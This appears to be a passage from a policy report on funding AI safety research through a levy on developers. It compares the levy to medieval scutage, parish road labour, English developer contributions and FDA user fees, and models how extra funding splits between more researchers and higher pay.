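The law is less clear once the fund publishes. Suppose Congress made developers pay a private board, and the board issued a report urging governments to halt the training of larger models. A developer could argue that the law had forced it to pay for a political opinion it rejected. The board could reply that, as in *Glickman*, the levy was part of a wider regulatory scheme, but the United States had no federal scheme of AI safety regulation in late 2026. The Court has also become stricter about compulsory fees since *Glickman*, and in 2018 it ruled that public employees need not pay a union they haven't joined.

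Under *Johanns*, the government could defend the levy by controlling what the fund publishes, but the research would then lose the independence that made people trust HEI's work. A university researcher would not want an official to approve every sentence of a paper on deceptive models, and developers could weaken the paper by lobbying the official.

An ordinary tax avoids most of the difficulty. Developers would pay the Treasury, and a public agency would award grants on scientific merit, as UKRI does with the gambling levy. Taxpayers have no general right to withhold money because they dislike a grant recipient's conclusions. In *Board of Regents v. Southworth* (2000), the US Supreme Court also allowed a public university to charge students a fee that supported groups some of them opposed, provided that it distributed the money without favouring any viewpoint. An AI research levy differs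 from a student fee, but a fund that followed the same rule would be easier to defend. The law could also forbid recipients to spend levy money on lobbying or public campaigns, which would remove the most obvious target for a lawsuit and would hardly affect the research.

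## When service obligations were turned into taxes

The funds described so far collected money from the start. Other public obligations began as duties to serve, and governments later took money instead, a change called commutation. England did this with knight service, road repair and, in part, the works that builders owe to local councils. A legal duty on AI developers could also be commuted. A developer that must lend 100 researchers or set aside 25,000 chips may soon offer to pay instead, and the government may prefer the money.

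### Why medieval kings preferred money to knights

After the Norman Conquest of 1066, English kings granted land to lords who had to supply a set number of knights in wartime. The lords granted some of this land to knights, who did the fighting. A knight's fee was the land that supported one knight. Custom usually limited a knight's unpaid service to forty days.

Forty days of service was too short for a long war in France. A king could instead take a payment called scutage, from the Latin for shield, and hire soldiers for as long as he needed them. According to The Magna Carta Project, English knights also had a poor reputation, partly because Henry II had banned the tournaments in which they could have practised. In a handbook of about 1177, excerpted in Medieval Sourcebook's *England*, Richard fitz Nigel, who ran the royal treasury, gave the more flattering reason that the king would rather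 risk mercenaries in war than his own people.

Lords had reasons to pay too. Scutage usually cost less than hiring a knight for forty days, and a lord could recover it from his own knights, sometimes at a profit. The abbey of Bury St Edmunds owed the king 40 knights but had granted land to 52, so if the king asked for £40, the abbot could collect £52 and keep £12. Knights passed the cost on to the people below them, and in 1196 even some unfree peasants in Northamptonshire acknowledged that they owed scutage to their lords.

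In law, the king alone decided whether to take knights or money (scutage), whereas men drafted in the American Civil War could choose, from 1863, to pay a fee instead of serving. In practice, many English lords seem to have had some choice too.

### How many days of fighting a scutage bought

In 1159 Henry II charged two marks for each knight's fee to pay for a campaign against Toulouse. A mark was 160 pence and knights then usually earned 8 pence a day, so two marks was enough to hire a replacement for forty days.

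The historian J. H. Round concluded from this match in the 1890s that scutage was the price of a substitute. Smith (2010), in *Servicium Debitum and Scutage in Twelfth Century England*, argues that Round had picked an exceptional year. Henry usually charged one mark or one pound, enough to pay a knight for only 20 or 30 days. Smith thinks custom had fixed these rates before a knight's pay reached 8 pence a day, and that Henry charged two marks only in emergencies.

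The table shows how long each payment would hire a knight at different rates of pay.

| Scutage per knight's fee | 8 pence a day | 12 pence a day | 24 pence a day | 36 pence a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One mark (160 pence) | 20 days | 13 days | 7 days | 4 days |
| One pound (240 pence) | 30 days | 20 days | 10 days | 7 days |
| Two marks (320 pence) | 40 days | 27 days | 13 days | 9 days |
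| Three marks (480 pence) | 60 days | 40 days | 20 days | 13 days |

Historians disagree about how fast knights' pay rose. Feeney (1985), in *The effects of King John's scutages on East Anglian subjects*, puts it at 24 to 36 pence a day by 1200. At that rate, two marks would have hired a knight for about 9 to 13 days. Smith finds knights earning 12 pence a day in the 1190s and places the rise to 24 pence at the very end of John's reign, in about 1216. On Smith's dates, two marks would still have hired a knight for nearly four weeks in 1200.

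Either way, the king had to keep raising the rate to hire knights for the same number of days. In 1214 John charged three marks, the highest rate of his reign. Knights then earned 24 pence a day, so this hired one for 20 days, the same as one mark had bought when they earned 8 pence.

### What Henry II collected in 1159 and 1165

The royal accounts for 1159 show about £8,960 due, and Henry collected 91% of it. (A chronicler gave the total as £180,000, some twenty times too high.) Scutage in the strict sense made up only about £2,100 of this, since by Smith's rough count lords paid for fewer than 1,600 knights at two marks each. The rest came from "gifts" that Henry demanded, largely from the church.

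With the money he collected, he could have hired about 6,100 knights for forty days or 670 for a year, a choice that knight service did not give him.

The accounts for 1165, when Henry attacked the Welsh, are more detailed. Latimer, in *Henry II's Campaign against the Welsh in 1165*, divides the money as follows:

| Source | Charged | Paid in the first year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scutage | £1,607 | £1,134 |
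| Charges for foot soldiers and some knights | £3,360 | £2,309 |
| Towns, coin makers and others | £1,263 | £1,186 |
| Total | £6,230 | £4,629 |

Smith's total for the year is lower, with £5,431 due and 66% of it paid. Latimer traces £900 to £1,500 in direct spending on the campaign in the same accounts, but he estimates the full cost at more than £7,500. Scutage paid in the first year would have covered only about 15% of that.

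Henry set the larger charge more sensibly. He worked out what he needed and what it would cost, then divided the bill among lords and churches roughly by their ability to pay. The usual unit was 15 shillings and 3 pence, or 183 pence, which was half a year's pay for a foot soldier at a penny a day. The £2,309 would pay more than 3,000 foot soldiers for six months. The church paid almost half of it. On average, the charge took more than three and a half times what scutage would have taken from the same estates, but Latimer found no sign of complaints.

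Henry's campaign failed even though he could pay for soldiers. A research fund can similarly pay for staff and computing time without getting a useful result. Henry does not seem to have used this kind of charge again.

### The knights who kept serving

Many knights still served in person. Smith estimated how many by starting with the number of knights' fees taxed in 1168, when a tax applied to nearly all of them, and subtracting the fees that paid scutage in other years.

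| Year | Knights who served | Knights whose service lords replaced with money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1161 | 3,550 | 1,573 |
| 1162 | 3,569 | 1,553 |
| 1172 | 2,104 | 3,585 |
| 1187 | 2,340 | 2,783 |

This method counts people who didn't serve as having served if they are missing from the accounts, so the first column is probably too high. The 1187 figures are especially uncertain. But even if a third of the knights counted as serving in 1161 stayed at home, more served than paid. Paying was usually cheaper, so Smith thinks many served out of a sense of personal obligation to the king.

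Feeney finds a similar pattern among the great lords of eastern England under John. The earls of Arundel, Norfolk and Surrey owed no scutage in 1199, 1201, 1202 or 1203 because they served. Smaller lords were more likely to pay, and some of them fell into debt. Gilbert de Tany, who had seven and a half knights' fees, tried to buy his way out of all but one of John's campaigns, and by 1214 he owed nearly £350.

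When leading lords fought beside a king, they showed that they thought his cause was just, as the Magna Carta Project points out. A king who took their money and hired mercenaries instead lost that show of support. Similarly, AI developers that send engineers to work with outside evaluators may learn things and accept findings that they would ignore if they only sent money.

In 1197 Richard I tried to fix the forty-day problem without giving up service. He asked lords to send one knight in ten for a whole year, hoping to keep 300 in the field. Ten knights serving forty days each provide 400 days of fighting, slightly more than one knight serving for a year. Two bishops refused, saying they owed no service overseas. Legislators could apply the same reasoning to compulsory secondments, because one researcher on loan for a year would probably achieve far more than ten who each stayed forty days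 and spent half that time learning the host's systems.

### King John and the demand for consent

Henry II levied seven scutages in 35 years, Richard four in ten, and John eleven in 17. John also charged many lords "fines" for permission to stay at home, with no fixed rate. He took money from people who had never owed knight service, including a man who held land in return for turning a spit in the royal kitchen.

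John was asking for fewer knights at the same time, and the duty to serve had become mostly a reason to charge people money. Geoffrey FitzPeter, his chief minister, owed more than 98 knights but provided 10 for the Irish campaign of 1210. The Earl of Surrey sent 8 instead of the 60 he owed.

The worst dispute followed John's cancelled expedition to France in 1205. He had gathered an army before his advisers talked him out of going, and he charged scutage at two marks anyway. Lords who always fought in person now had to pay, even though there had been no campaign for them to join. The Earl of Clare and Robert fitzWalter paid nothing. Roger Bigod, the Earl of Norfolk, paid only for the 60 knights he admitted owing, although the king wanted payment for about twice as many.

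Bigod's quarrel was about the tax base. Henry II had made lords list all their knights in 1166, then tried to charge for those above the old quotas, and many lords refused to pay for them. Lords paid 87% of the scutage due in 1162 but 68% in 1172, and the disputed knights accounted for 9 of the 30 percentage points still unpaid that year. The old quotas suited lords because they did not grow with what a lord had, and OpenAI's 2023 compute pledge suited OpenAI for much the same reason.

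In 1211 Bigod offered John 2,000 marks to cut his quota from 120 knights to 60 for life and to suspend demands for arrears. At two marks per knight, the lower quota would save him 120 marks per scutage. He would need almost 17 scutages to recover his money, or fewer counting the arrears, so he seems to have been paying for certainty. Feeney argues that great lords could afford what John asked and rebelled more against his arbitrary methods than against the amounts, though smaller lords like Gilbert de Tany had good reason to object to the amounts too.

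In June 1215, the rebels won a rule on consent in Magna Carta. Clause 12, in The Magna Carta Project's translation, barred any scutage or aid (another tax on landholders) except "by the common counsel of our kingdom". It made exceptions for ransoming the king, knighting his eldest son and marrying off his eldest daughter once. An earlier draft had proposed a limit of one mark per fee, with more in a military emergency if the barons agreed, but prices had already risen too far for that limit to be realistic.

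Later versions of the charter dropped clause 12, and the 1217 version promised only that scutage would follow Henry II's practice. Kings still usually sought the barons' assent in the following decades. Scutage faded in the fourteenth century. By then, so many people held parts of the same fief that they often went to court over who owed the payment.

A king could use knights only in a war and could not keep them unpaid for long after forty days, but John could ask for money in any year. An AI law that replaced duties with a levy would lose a similar limit. A duty to help evaluators examine new models requires nothing of a developer in a year when it has no new model, but a levy continues until the legislature repeals it. A fixed term, such as five years, would make the government return to the legislature and show what the money had bought.

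Money is a worse substitute for service in research than it was in medieval warfare. Mercenaries needed no help from the knight they replaced, but an outside researcher often needs the developer's code, records and unreleased models. A king could also count the soldiers who turned up, whereas counting researchers gives little idea of whether they are working on anything important.

### Road labour in English parishes and New York towns

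In 1555 Parliament made English parishes responsible for repairing their own roads. Householders had to work on them for four days a year, which Parliament soon raised to six. Farmers with plough teams had to send carts and men. Each parish chose residents as unpaid surveyors to direct the work, and they didn't need to know anything about roads.

Suppose 100 households each owed six days of labour. The surveyor would have 600 days, but most would come within a few weeks and from reluctant workers. Two hired workers could instead provide 300 days each. They could clear a drain in November before the water ruined the road, and they would get better at the job. Some residents also preferred to pay, since a farmer whose fields needed work could lose more from a day on the roads than a labourer's daily wage. Long before 1835, the law let many people pay instead of serving.

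The Highway Act of 1835 ended the labour duty and left parishes to fund road repairs through rates, a local tax based on property value. A labourer had owed as many days of work as a shopkeeper with a much better house, but under the rates the shopkeeper paid more. Parishes could spend the money on regular workers, stone and, if they were large enough, a surveyor who knew the trade.

Residents could no longer meet their obligations with spare time. A farmer could lend an idle cart in a quiet week and lose almost nothing, but he had to pay the rates in cash. Similarly, an AI developer could lose little by lending chips that stand idle overnight, but would have to pay a levy in cash. Idle chips may be scarce at the moment, since Anthropic says that demand exceeds its compute.

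From 1898, New York encouraged its towns to make the change by giving state aid to those that replaced road labour with a money tax. A hypothetical example shows why a town might agree without being forced to. Suppose a town's residents owed labour nominally worth $2,000 but did $1,200 worth of useful work. If the town taxed them $1,500 instead and the state added a quarter of that, the town would have $1,875 to spend. Residents would owe less than before, and the town could get over 50% more roadwork if it hired competent people.

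It is hard to tell how much either change improved the roads. In England, turnpike trusts had taken over many main roads and charged tolls for their upkeep well before 1835. Engineers such as John McAdam had introduced better surfaces, and railways soon took away much of the long-distance traffic. Comparing English roads before and after 1835 would mix these effects with the effect of the change. In New York, the towns that switched early probably already cared more about their roads, and they also got extra money. A fair test would compare similar towns with the same total budget, some using labour and some using cash.

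The case for paid road workers therefore rests mainly on common sense, which is fairly persuasive here. Almost anyone can tell whether somebody has filled a hole in the road. The residents who paid for repairs also used the roads, so they had a reason to complain about bad work. AI safety research has neither advantage. Few people can judge whether a test for deception is any good, and many of the people it protects will never hear of it.

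Road labour is a closer match for a law that would require every technical employee of an AI company to spend six days a year on safety research. Such a law would produce many hours of work, but most of them would be nearly useless. Developers would do better to pay for a smaller permanent team.

### What English builders owe to councils

English councils can refuse planning permission for a building scheme if they think its effects on the area are unacceptable. To get permission, builders often agree to provide things such as affordable homes, a new junction or money for a school. These deals are called Section 106 agreements, after a section of a 1990 planning law. Builders can contribute in money or in kind, according to *UK National Audit Office report recommends improvements to developer funding system*, a summary by CIHT, a professional body for transport specialists. The agreements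 delivered 44% of affordable homes in 2023–24, according to the National Audit Office's *Improving local areas through developer funding* (2025).

Councils negotiate each agreement separately, and a builder can argue that the council's demands would make the scheme unprofitable. To check this, the council has to estimate sale prices, building costs and land value, and the builder knows much of this better. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending, found that larger builders have more skill and resources for these negotiations than councils do. An AI regulator that had to negotiate each developer's contribution would have the same disadvantage, and probably a larger one.

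Since 2010 councils have been able to charge a Community Infrastructure Levy, usually at a fixed rate per square metre of new floor space. A council publishes its rates after an independent examiner has reviewed them. At £100 per square metre, a scheme of 100 homes of 90 square metres each would owe £900,000. The builder can work this out before buying the land and offer less for it, which shifts some of the cost to the landowner. This is harder to do when nobody knows what the council will ask for.

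Charging a standard rate means giving up some money in return for this certainty. Suppose one scheme could afford to contribute £1.5 million and another £600,000. To avoid stopping either, the council can charge each no more than £600,000, or £1.2 million in total. A perfect negotiator would get £2.1 million. But a council that was outmatched and got only half of what each could afford would raise £1.05 million, less than the standard charge. The case for a fixed rate is therefore stronger when the public side has less information.

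The levy has only partly replaced negotiation. About half of planning authorities charged it in 2024, fourteen years after it became available. Where land is cheap, even a low charge might stop some building. Councils that charge the levy still use Section 106 agreements for affordable homes and for works that a particular site needs.

They have good reason to keep both. *Unspent Developer Contributions 2026* (2026), from the Home Builders Federation, the builders' trade body, describes Section 106 contributions as a way to offset the effects of a specific development. If 100 new homes would overload a junction, an agreement can make the builder improve that junction before anyone moves in. The council can spend levy money on a different project miles away, which may be a better use of it but would leave the junction overloaded.

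### Money that councils had not spent

A council that collects money from builders still has to do the work itself. The National Audit Office's *NAO identifies need for improvements to developer funding system* reported unspent funds, staffing gaps at councils and incomplete data in 2025. The unspent money cannot all be attributed to the levy, because builders also pay cash under Section 106 agreements.

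Some delay is reasonable. If a school costs £9 million and each scheme contributes £900,000, the council has to wait for ten schemes. But the money buys less if prices rise during the wait, the same problem King John had with the price of knights. If building costs grow by 5% a year, £900,000 left for five years in an account that pays no interest will pay for only about £705,000 worth of work at the original prices.

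Councils also need to know what they are saving for. Specification Online's *Housing developer levy funds fail to reach local communities* (2025) reports that Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that the number of English planning authorities with an up-to-date local plan had fallen from 149 in 2019 to 86, or 29% of the total. Without a plan, a council may struggle to ask for the right amount or coordinate what several builders provide. An AI research fund would need a similar list of priorities, although discoveries can't be planned as precisely as schools.

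Contributions in kind have gone wrong too. The auditors found affordable homes that builders could not sell. Problems among the housing associations and similar landlords that normally buy these homes have held up the system. Compute donated to non-profits could go unused in the same way.

The National Audit Office could not conclude that the system as a whole gave good value for money, but it recommended using the levy more widely where practical. The Public Accounts Committee asked the government to identify suitable areas. Neither treated the unspent money as a reason to go back to negotiating everything, and they were probably right, since negotiation depends on the same overstretched staff.

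Councils have advantages that an AI fund would lack. They have built roads and schools for generations, plenty of contractors will bid for the work, and a housing estate can't move abroad to escape the charge. Research managers have far less evidence for estimating what a reliable method for detecting deceptive models would cost, or for judging whether anyone can produce one.

### When a payment can replace a duty

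Replacing a duty to provide a service with a payment worked best when the service was already for sale. Kings could hire knights, and parishes could hire labourers. Of the things AI safety research needs, computing time is the easiest to buy, specialist staff are harder to hire, and access to an unreleased model is not for sale.

Some service obligations depend on who serves. A jury is supposed to consist of ordinary citizens, even though professional jurors would probably understand the evidence better. The same may be partly true of a safety team inside a frontier developer. Its members can object to a decision before the company makes it, which an outside group cannot do even with a larger budget.

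The payment also has to rise and fall with the price of computing. The 25,000 chips in the earlier example cost about $440 million a year at $2 per chip-hour. If a law fixed the payment at that amount and the price rose to $3, the payment would cover only about 16,700 chips. If the price fell to $1, it would cover 50,000, and developers could fairly complain. A law could avoid both problems by setting a number of chip-hours and multiplying it by the average market price each year, much as Henry II multiplied days of service by a soldier's pay. It should also specify the type of chip.

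When a developer pays instead of performing a duty, the payment should count towards that duty. King John sometimes charged lords both scutage and a fine for the same campaign, and some had to pay scutage even though they had served. Similarly, an AI developer that paid instead of setting aside 25,000 chips, and then had to set aside 25,000 anyway, would be meeting the same obligation twice. But it is reasonable to charge for one thing and require another. Councils take the levy for general infrastructure and still require a builder to fix the junction. A government could likewise take money instead of compute and still require developers to give evaluators access.

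The agency that spends the money should be ready before full payment begins. It could take a tenth of the planned amount in its first year, about $44 million in this example, and collect more only as it hired people who could choose and supervise projects. Until then, developers could continue to supply some compute directly. This would delay some of the research, but councils' unspent balances suggest that collecting all the money at once might not produce it any sooner.

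## Whether levy money can buy specialist expertise

Scutage worked because a king with money could find soldiers to hire. An AI research fund would need people who can run experiments on large models and judge the results, and only about 600 people did technical safety work in 2025. A levy might add many more researchers or mostly raise the pay of those 600, depending on how many others would join the field for better pay.

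### How many researchers a bigger budget buys

Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, starts from the fact that spending on researchers equals the number of researchers multiplied by their average pay. If the number is fixed, doubling the spending doubles their pay and buys no extra research.

Usually the number isn't completely fixed. Suppose that a 1% rise in pay brings in e percent more researcher time, where e is the supply elasticity. With L for researcher time and w for pay:

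L = A × w^e

The constant A reflects how many people have the skills and the interest. Total spending on researchers is

S = w × L = A × w^(1 + e)

If spending grows by a factor k, then w^(1 + e) must also grow by k, so pay grows by k^(1/(1 + e)). Putting that into the first equation shows that researcher time grows by

k^(e/(1 + e))

If the elasticity of researcher time with respect to pay (e) is 0.5, doubling spending raises researcher time by 26% and pay by 59%. If e is 2, researcher time rises by 59% and pay by 26%.

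| Supply elasticity | Spending doubles: researcher time | Spending doubles: pay | Spending grows tenfold: researcher time | Spending grows tenfold: pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | no change | +100% | no change | +900% |
| 0.5 | +26% | +59% | +115% | +364% |
| 1 | +41% | +41% | +216% | +216% |
| 2 | +59% | +26% | +364% | +115% |
| 5 | +78% | +12% | +581% | +47% |

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, paid experienced safety researchers $150 an hour, or about $300,000 for a full-time year. At that rate, 600 researchers would cost $180 million a year. If funders doubled that budget and the elasticity of researcher supply with respect to pay (e) was 0.5, there would be 156 more researchers, and everyone would earn about $476,000 a year. Each additional researcher would add $1.15 million to annual spending, because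 $106 million of the new money would go on raises for the original 600. If e was 2, there would be 352 more researchers, each adding about $511,000 to annual spending.

The raises aren't a loss to society, and they might keep some people in the field. But a legislature that had promised more research would get less of it from the levy than the budget suggested.

The levy would buy even less researcher time if other funders withdrew. If they cut their own funding by 60% of what the levy raised, spending would grow by 40% instead of 100%, and with e = 0.5 researcher time would grow by only 12%. Romer says a subsidy can fail either because it doesn't increase total spending or because the extra spending goes into pay. On the first problem, he notes that US tax authorities disallowed 20–30% of the research spending that companies claimed for a tax credit each year, which suggests that companies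 were relabelling a lot of other spending as research.

The formula describes a whole field. A single institute can hire as many people as it likes if it pays enough, but it may take them from another institute. Van Reenen (2022), in *Innovation and Human Capital Policy*, cites a study which found that the Diamond Light Source, a large British X-ray facility, increased research in its area mostly by drawing activity from elsewhere in the country. A new AI safety institute that recruited 50 people from university groups would likewise mostly relocate existing research.

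Recruiting from capability teams, by contrast, would add to safety research and slow capability research slightly. Those teams include many people with the right technical skills, which is the best reason to think that e is fairly high for AI safety, perhaps higher than for science in general. But developers also pay the most to keep these people, and someone who is good at making a model faster may need a year or two to become good at testing it for deception.

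Extra money also produces more research when part of it buys equipment. Suppose research depends equally on staff and compute, and the price of compute doesn't change. If a fund doubles its spending on both and e is 0.5, it gets twice the compute and 26% more staff time, and research output rises by about 59% (√(2 × 1.26) ≈ 1.59). Romer accepts that equipment may be easier to expand than staff, but he argues that a government with this aim should pay for equipment directly instead of subsidising salaries as well. Equipment made up only 5–7% of university research spending when he wrote. Compute's share of spending on AI safety research is probably much higher.

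### Scientists' pay and federal research budgets

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, tested whether research funding raises researchers' pay. Most research spending is on salaries, and he argued that the supply of research workers is quite inelastic. He compared scientists' wages in the Current Population Survey, a regular survey of American households, with changes in federal research spending over time. He used direct government spending, so companies could not have inflated the figures by relabelling their other work as research.

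Scientists' and engineers' wages rose significantly when federal research spending did, especially in fields useful for defence. Between 1980 and 1984, during a military build-up, federal research spending rose by 11% as a share of GDP. According to Romer's summary, Goolsbee's estimates imply that this raised physicists' wages by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' wages by 5%.

Applying the supply formula to these numbers gives an e of about 0.7 for physicists and 1.1 for aeronautical engineers. These estimates are rough because they assume that total spending on each profession also rose by 11%. Private employers hired physicists too, so total spending on them may have risen by less, and e would be lower. If the build-up favoured physicists over other scientists, spending on them may have risen by more, and e would be higher.

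Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of how well research funding works may be 30–50% too high. On that basis, a $100 million programme would achieve what people expected from a $67–77 million one. He also pointed out that employers with no government money have to pay the higher wages too, so they can afford less research. A levy could shrink developers' own safety teams in the same way. If a public fund bid up the pay of interpretability researchers, a developer with a fixed safety budget would employ fewer of them.

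Later evidence from the Netherlands supports the idea that workers capture part of a subsidy. Lokshin and Mohnen (2013), in *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?*, followed Dutch companies from 1997 to 2004, when a tax scheme covered part of the cost of their research staff. The elasticity of pay with respect to the share covered was 0.2 in the short run and 0.24 in the long run. At the short-run elasticity, raising the share from 40% of pay to 44% would raise pay by about 2%, or half of the extra subsidy. The effect was slightly larger in the long run, whereas we would expect it to shrink if new researchers were arriving quickly and bringing pay back down.

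Other studies find more encouraging results. Van Reenen reports that he and two colleagues found that a 10% increase in publicly funded research led to a 4% increase in private research. They used changes in defence research budgets, which often happen for political reasons unrelated to how promising the science is. Their result seems to contradict Goolsbee's warning that public funding crowds out private research, but the two findings are easier to reconcile than they look, because private spending can rise through higher pay for researchers as well as through hiring more of them.

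Van Reenen also explains why many evaluations of research subsidies could miss the wage effect. These evaluations compare companies that got a subsidy with similar companies that didn't. If the subsidy raises researchers' pay everywhere, both groups pay more and the comparison doesn't show the increase. The subsidised companies may also have hired their extra staff from the unsubsidised ones. The policy would then look successful even if the country had no more researchers than before.

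None of this evidence is about AI safety, and nobody has measured e for the field. The number of grant applications suggests that it isn't close to zero. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications for 60 grants, and the AI Safety Fund's second round received over 100 proposals for 11 grants. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably capable of useful work. But researchers apply more often when more money is on offer, and one person can send the same idea to several funders, so counting applications exaggerates the number of spare researchers.

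Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have "far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them". There can be such a shortage even when plenty of people want to enter the field, if few of them can yet lead a project.

### Paying for training instead

Romer thought the United States had spent two decades subsidising the demand for scientists without asking where they would come from. He wanted the government to spend a similar amount, about $2–2.5 billion a year, on increasing the supply.

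In Romer's account, universities didn't respond much to demand. Among white students, 12% began university planning to study natural sciences and 9% engineering, but only 8% and 5% of those who graduated had degrees in those fields. Students found it harder to get good grades in science. At 21 selective universities, 54% of the students in a set of second-level mathematics courses got an A or a B, compared with 85% in English. Romer's research assistant also wrote to 60 leading graduate programmes in science and engineering, and none told him what their graduates earned, which matters because higher pay can't attract students who don't know about it.

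Romer proposed three programmes. Universities would get grants of about $10,000 for each additional science or engineering degree they awarded. National exams would check that universities hadn't simply relabelled other degrees or made the courses easier. Promising students would get fellowships of $20,000 a year for three years of graduate study, which they could take to any university. Romer suggested choosing the fellows at random from a pool of good candidates, so that the government could compare them with those who missed out and see whether the money had made a difference.

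In the supply formula, training increases A. If training multiplies A by g while spending grows by a factor k, researcher time grows by

g^(1/(1 + e)) × k^(e/(1 + e))

In the earlier example, where spending doubles and e = 0.5, researcher time rises by 26% and pay by 59% without training. If training also enlarges the pool of researchers by 25%, researcher time rises by 46% and pay by 37%. If the pool doubles along with spending, the number of researchers doubles and pay stays the same. Training therefore lets a salary budget buy more researcher time, but without a budget for jobs it would mostly lower pay.

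The evidence since 2001 mostly supports Romer, with an important exception. Finland opened three technical universities in the 1960s and 1970s, and according to a study Van Reenen describes, they led to about 20% more US patents by Finnish inventors. Norwegian districts that got new colleges in the 1970s saw more research and faster technical progress after about a decade, provided the colleges focused on science and technology.

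The exception is Italy, which changed its entry requirements so that many more students could take science and engineering degrees. Innovation increased, but many of the graduates went to work in finance and other fields outside research. This problem is more awkward in AI safety, because the obvious alternative for someone trained in it is a job in capability research. A public programme could end up training staff for the developers whose models it was supposed to make safer.

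Suppose a year's training costs $150,000 per person and one trainee in four is still doing safety research a few years later. The programme has then made a one-off payment of $600,000 for each researcher it added, whereas raising salaries in the earlier example cost $1.15 million per extra researcher every year. The programme has lost some money if the other three trainees work in unrelated jobs, but it may have done more harm than good if all three speed up capability research. A fund could reduce this risk by paying for jobs as well as training, since people often leave a field because they can't find a post in it.

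Mentors may be harder to find than students. A short programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, such as the Anthropic Fellows Program, can enlarge the field faster than a new university. One of that programme's fellows was lead author of the August 2026 study that paid researchers $150 an hour. But mentoring takes experienced researchers away from their own research. If 100 of the 600 each spent a fifth of their time for a year teaching two trainees, the field would lose a year's work from the equivalent of 20 people, and it would gain 50 researchers if a quarter of the trainees stayed.

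The number of people doing technical safety work doubled from about 300 in 2022 to 600 in 2025, or 26% growth a year. If the field kept growing at that rate without a levy, it would add as many people in one year as a doubling of spending would with e = 0.5. Newcomers need salaries, so a levy might do more good by employing them than by competing for researchers who already have jobs.

Immigration can increase a country's supply of specialists much faster than training. By Romer's figures, the number of US citizens earning doctorates in natural science and engineering each year rose from about 8,000 to 10,000 between 1986 and 1995, while the number of non-citizens doubled from 4,500 to 9,000. Van Reenen adds that other countries have already paid for immigrants' education. For AI safety the gain is smaller than it looks, because a researcher who moves from Toronto to San Francisco doesn't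 increase the number of researchers worldwide. Moving may still make that person more useful, since most frontier developers are in California.

Bloom, Van Reenen and Williams (2019), in *A Toolkit of Policies to Promote Innovation*, judge that tax credits and direct funding work best in the short run and that increasing the supply of skilled people works better in the longer run. The supply of skilled people responds least in the short run, so part of the money spent then will go into higher pay. A government in a hurry may have to accept this, because training produces no skilled people in its first year.

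### Growing at a speed the field can absorb

American medical research is an example of a budget growing too fast and then stopping. In 1998 a group in Congress wanted to double the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) over ten years, and the Clinton administration chose to do it in five. The doubling was complete by 2003, and the budget then stayed roughly flat, so it shrank after adjusting for inflation.

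Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, found that the surge and subsequent slowdown in NIH funding caused substantial problems for researchers. When a funder offers more and bigger grants, researchers write more proposals. When it cuts back, they write even more, because each has a smaller chance of success. NIH complained that it could no longer support as many good proposals, and reviewers were overloaded. The extra money also did not fix the long-standing problems that put young people off scientific careers.

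A levy on AI revenue could easily repeat this, since the proceeds of a 1% levy on OpenAI might have jumped from $200 million to $700 million in about a year. A fund that spent the whole increase at once would drive up pay, and it would have to dismiss people if revenue fell. It could instead increase its budget by 30% a year, from $200 million to $260 million and then $338 million, and keep the rest in reserve. Freeman and Van Reenen recommend steady growth towards a target share of GDP, with bridging money to protect research teams from sudden changes. A reserve would also protect those teams, provided the finance ministry did not take it.

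They would also prefer a younger researcher when two proposals are equally good. A grant pays for a result and also trains the recipient, and somebody with 20 years of work ahead will use the training for longer. This argument is weaker for AI safety if the greatest danger comes soon. A fund that expected a crisis by 2030 would care more about who could do the best work this year.

### How drug companies' fees paid for reviewers

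The US Food and Drug Administration shows that charging an industry can buy expertise. Since 1992 drug companies have paid it fees to review their products. A company now pays more than $4 million to submit an application for a new drug based on clinical trials. In the first five years the fees paid for several hundred extra staff. The typical time to approve a new drug fell from about two years to about one by the end of the 1990s.

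The FDA was hiring doctors, chemists and statisticians, whose professions are so large that several hundred new jobs probably made little difference to their pay. In the formula, this means the FDA faced a high e. Several hundred new jobs in AI safety, however, would equal more than half of the existing technical field.

In the mid-2010s the FDA had hundreds of vacancies it had the money to fill but couldn't, partly because federal hiring was slow and drug companies paid more. In 2016 Congress let it hire scientists faster and pay some of them more than the usual federal scale allowed. An agency that received AI levy money would probably have the same trouble within a year if it had to follow ordinary civil-service pay and hiring rules.

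People have argued about whether the fees give companies influence over the FDA for as long as the fees have existed. A company pays the same amount whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so the agency gets no direct reward for approving it. But Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its review deadlines with the industry. Critics think this has led the agency to treat companies as customers. In 2008 a team led by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely than others to have safety problems later. FDA officials disputed the data. The deadlines might have caused some harm even if no company influenced a decision, because people make more mistakes when they hurry.

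The drug companies supported the fees because they wanted faster decisions from the FDA, which must approve a drug before they can sell it. AI developers have no such reason to pay for reviewers, because they don't need the US government's approval to release a model. The fees pay the FDA's reviewers, and the approval requirement also gets those reviewers the evidence they need, because a company that withholds its trial results can't sell the drug.

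### What a higher salary can attract

Public bodies pay specialists much less than AI companies can. The ordinary US federal pay scale ends a little below $200,000 a year, about two thirds of what a researcher would earn full-time at $150 an hour. The UK AI Security Institute advertised technical posts in 2025 at £65,000 to £145,000. Neither government can offer shares, which may be worth more than the salary at a company valued at a trillion dollars.

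A levy could close much of the salary gap quite cheaply. Paying 100 researchers an extra $200,000 each would cost $20 million a year, less than 3% of what a 0.1% levy on four companies' capital spending would raise. The bigger obstacle is political. Legislators may not want to pay a 28-year-old engineer more than a cabinet minister, and other scientists in the same department would ask why their work was worth less.

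A public institute doesn't have to match private-sector pay completely. Romer cites the economist Scott Stern's finding that people with science doctorates accept substantially lower wages if the job lets them keep doing science. A public institute can offer freedom to publish and work that matters to the public, and the UK institute also offers early access to models. These benefits probably make up for a salary a third lower, but they are less likely to make up for one a tenth of the size, except for people who already feel strongly about the work or have already made enough money.

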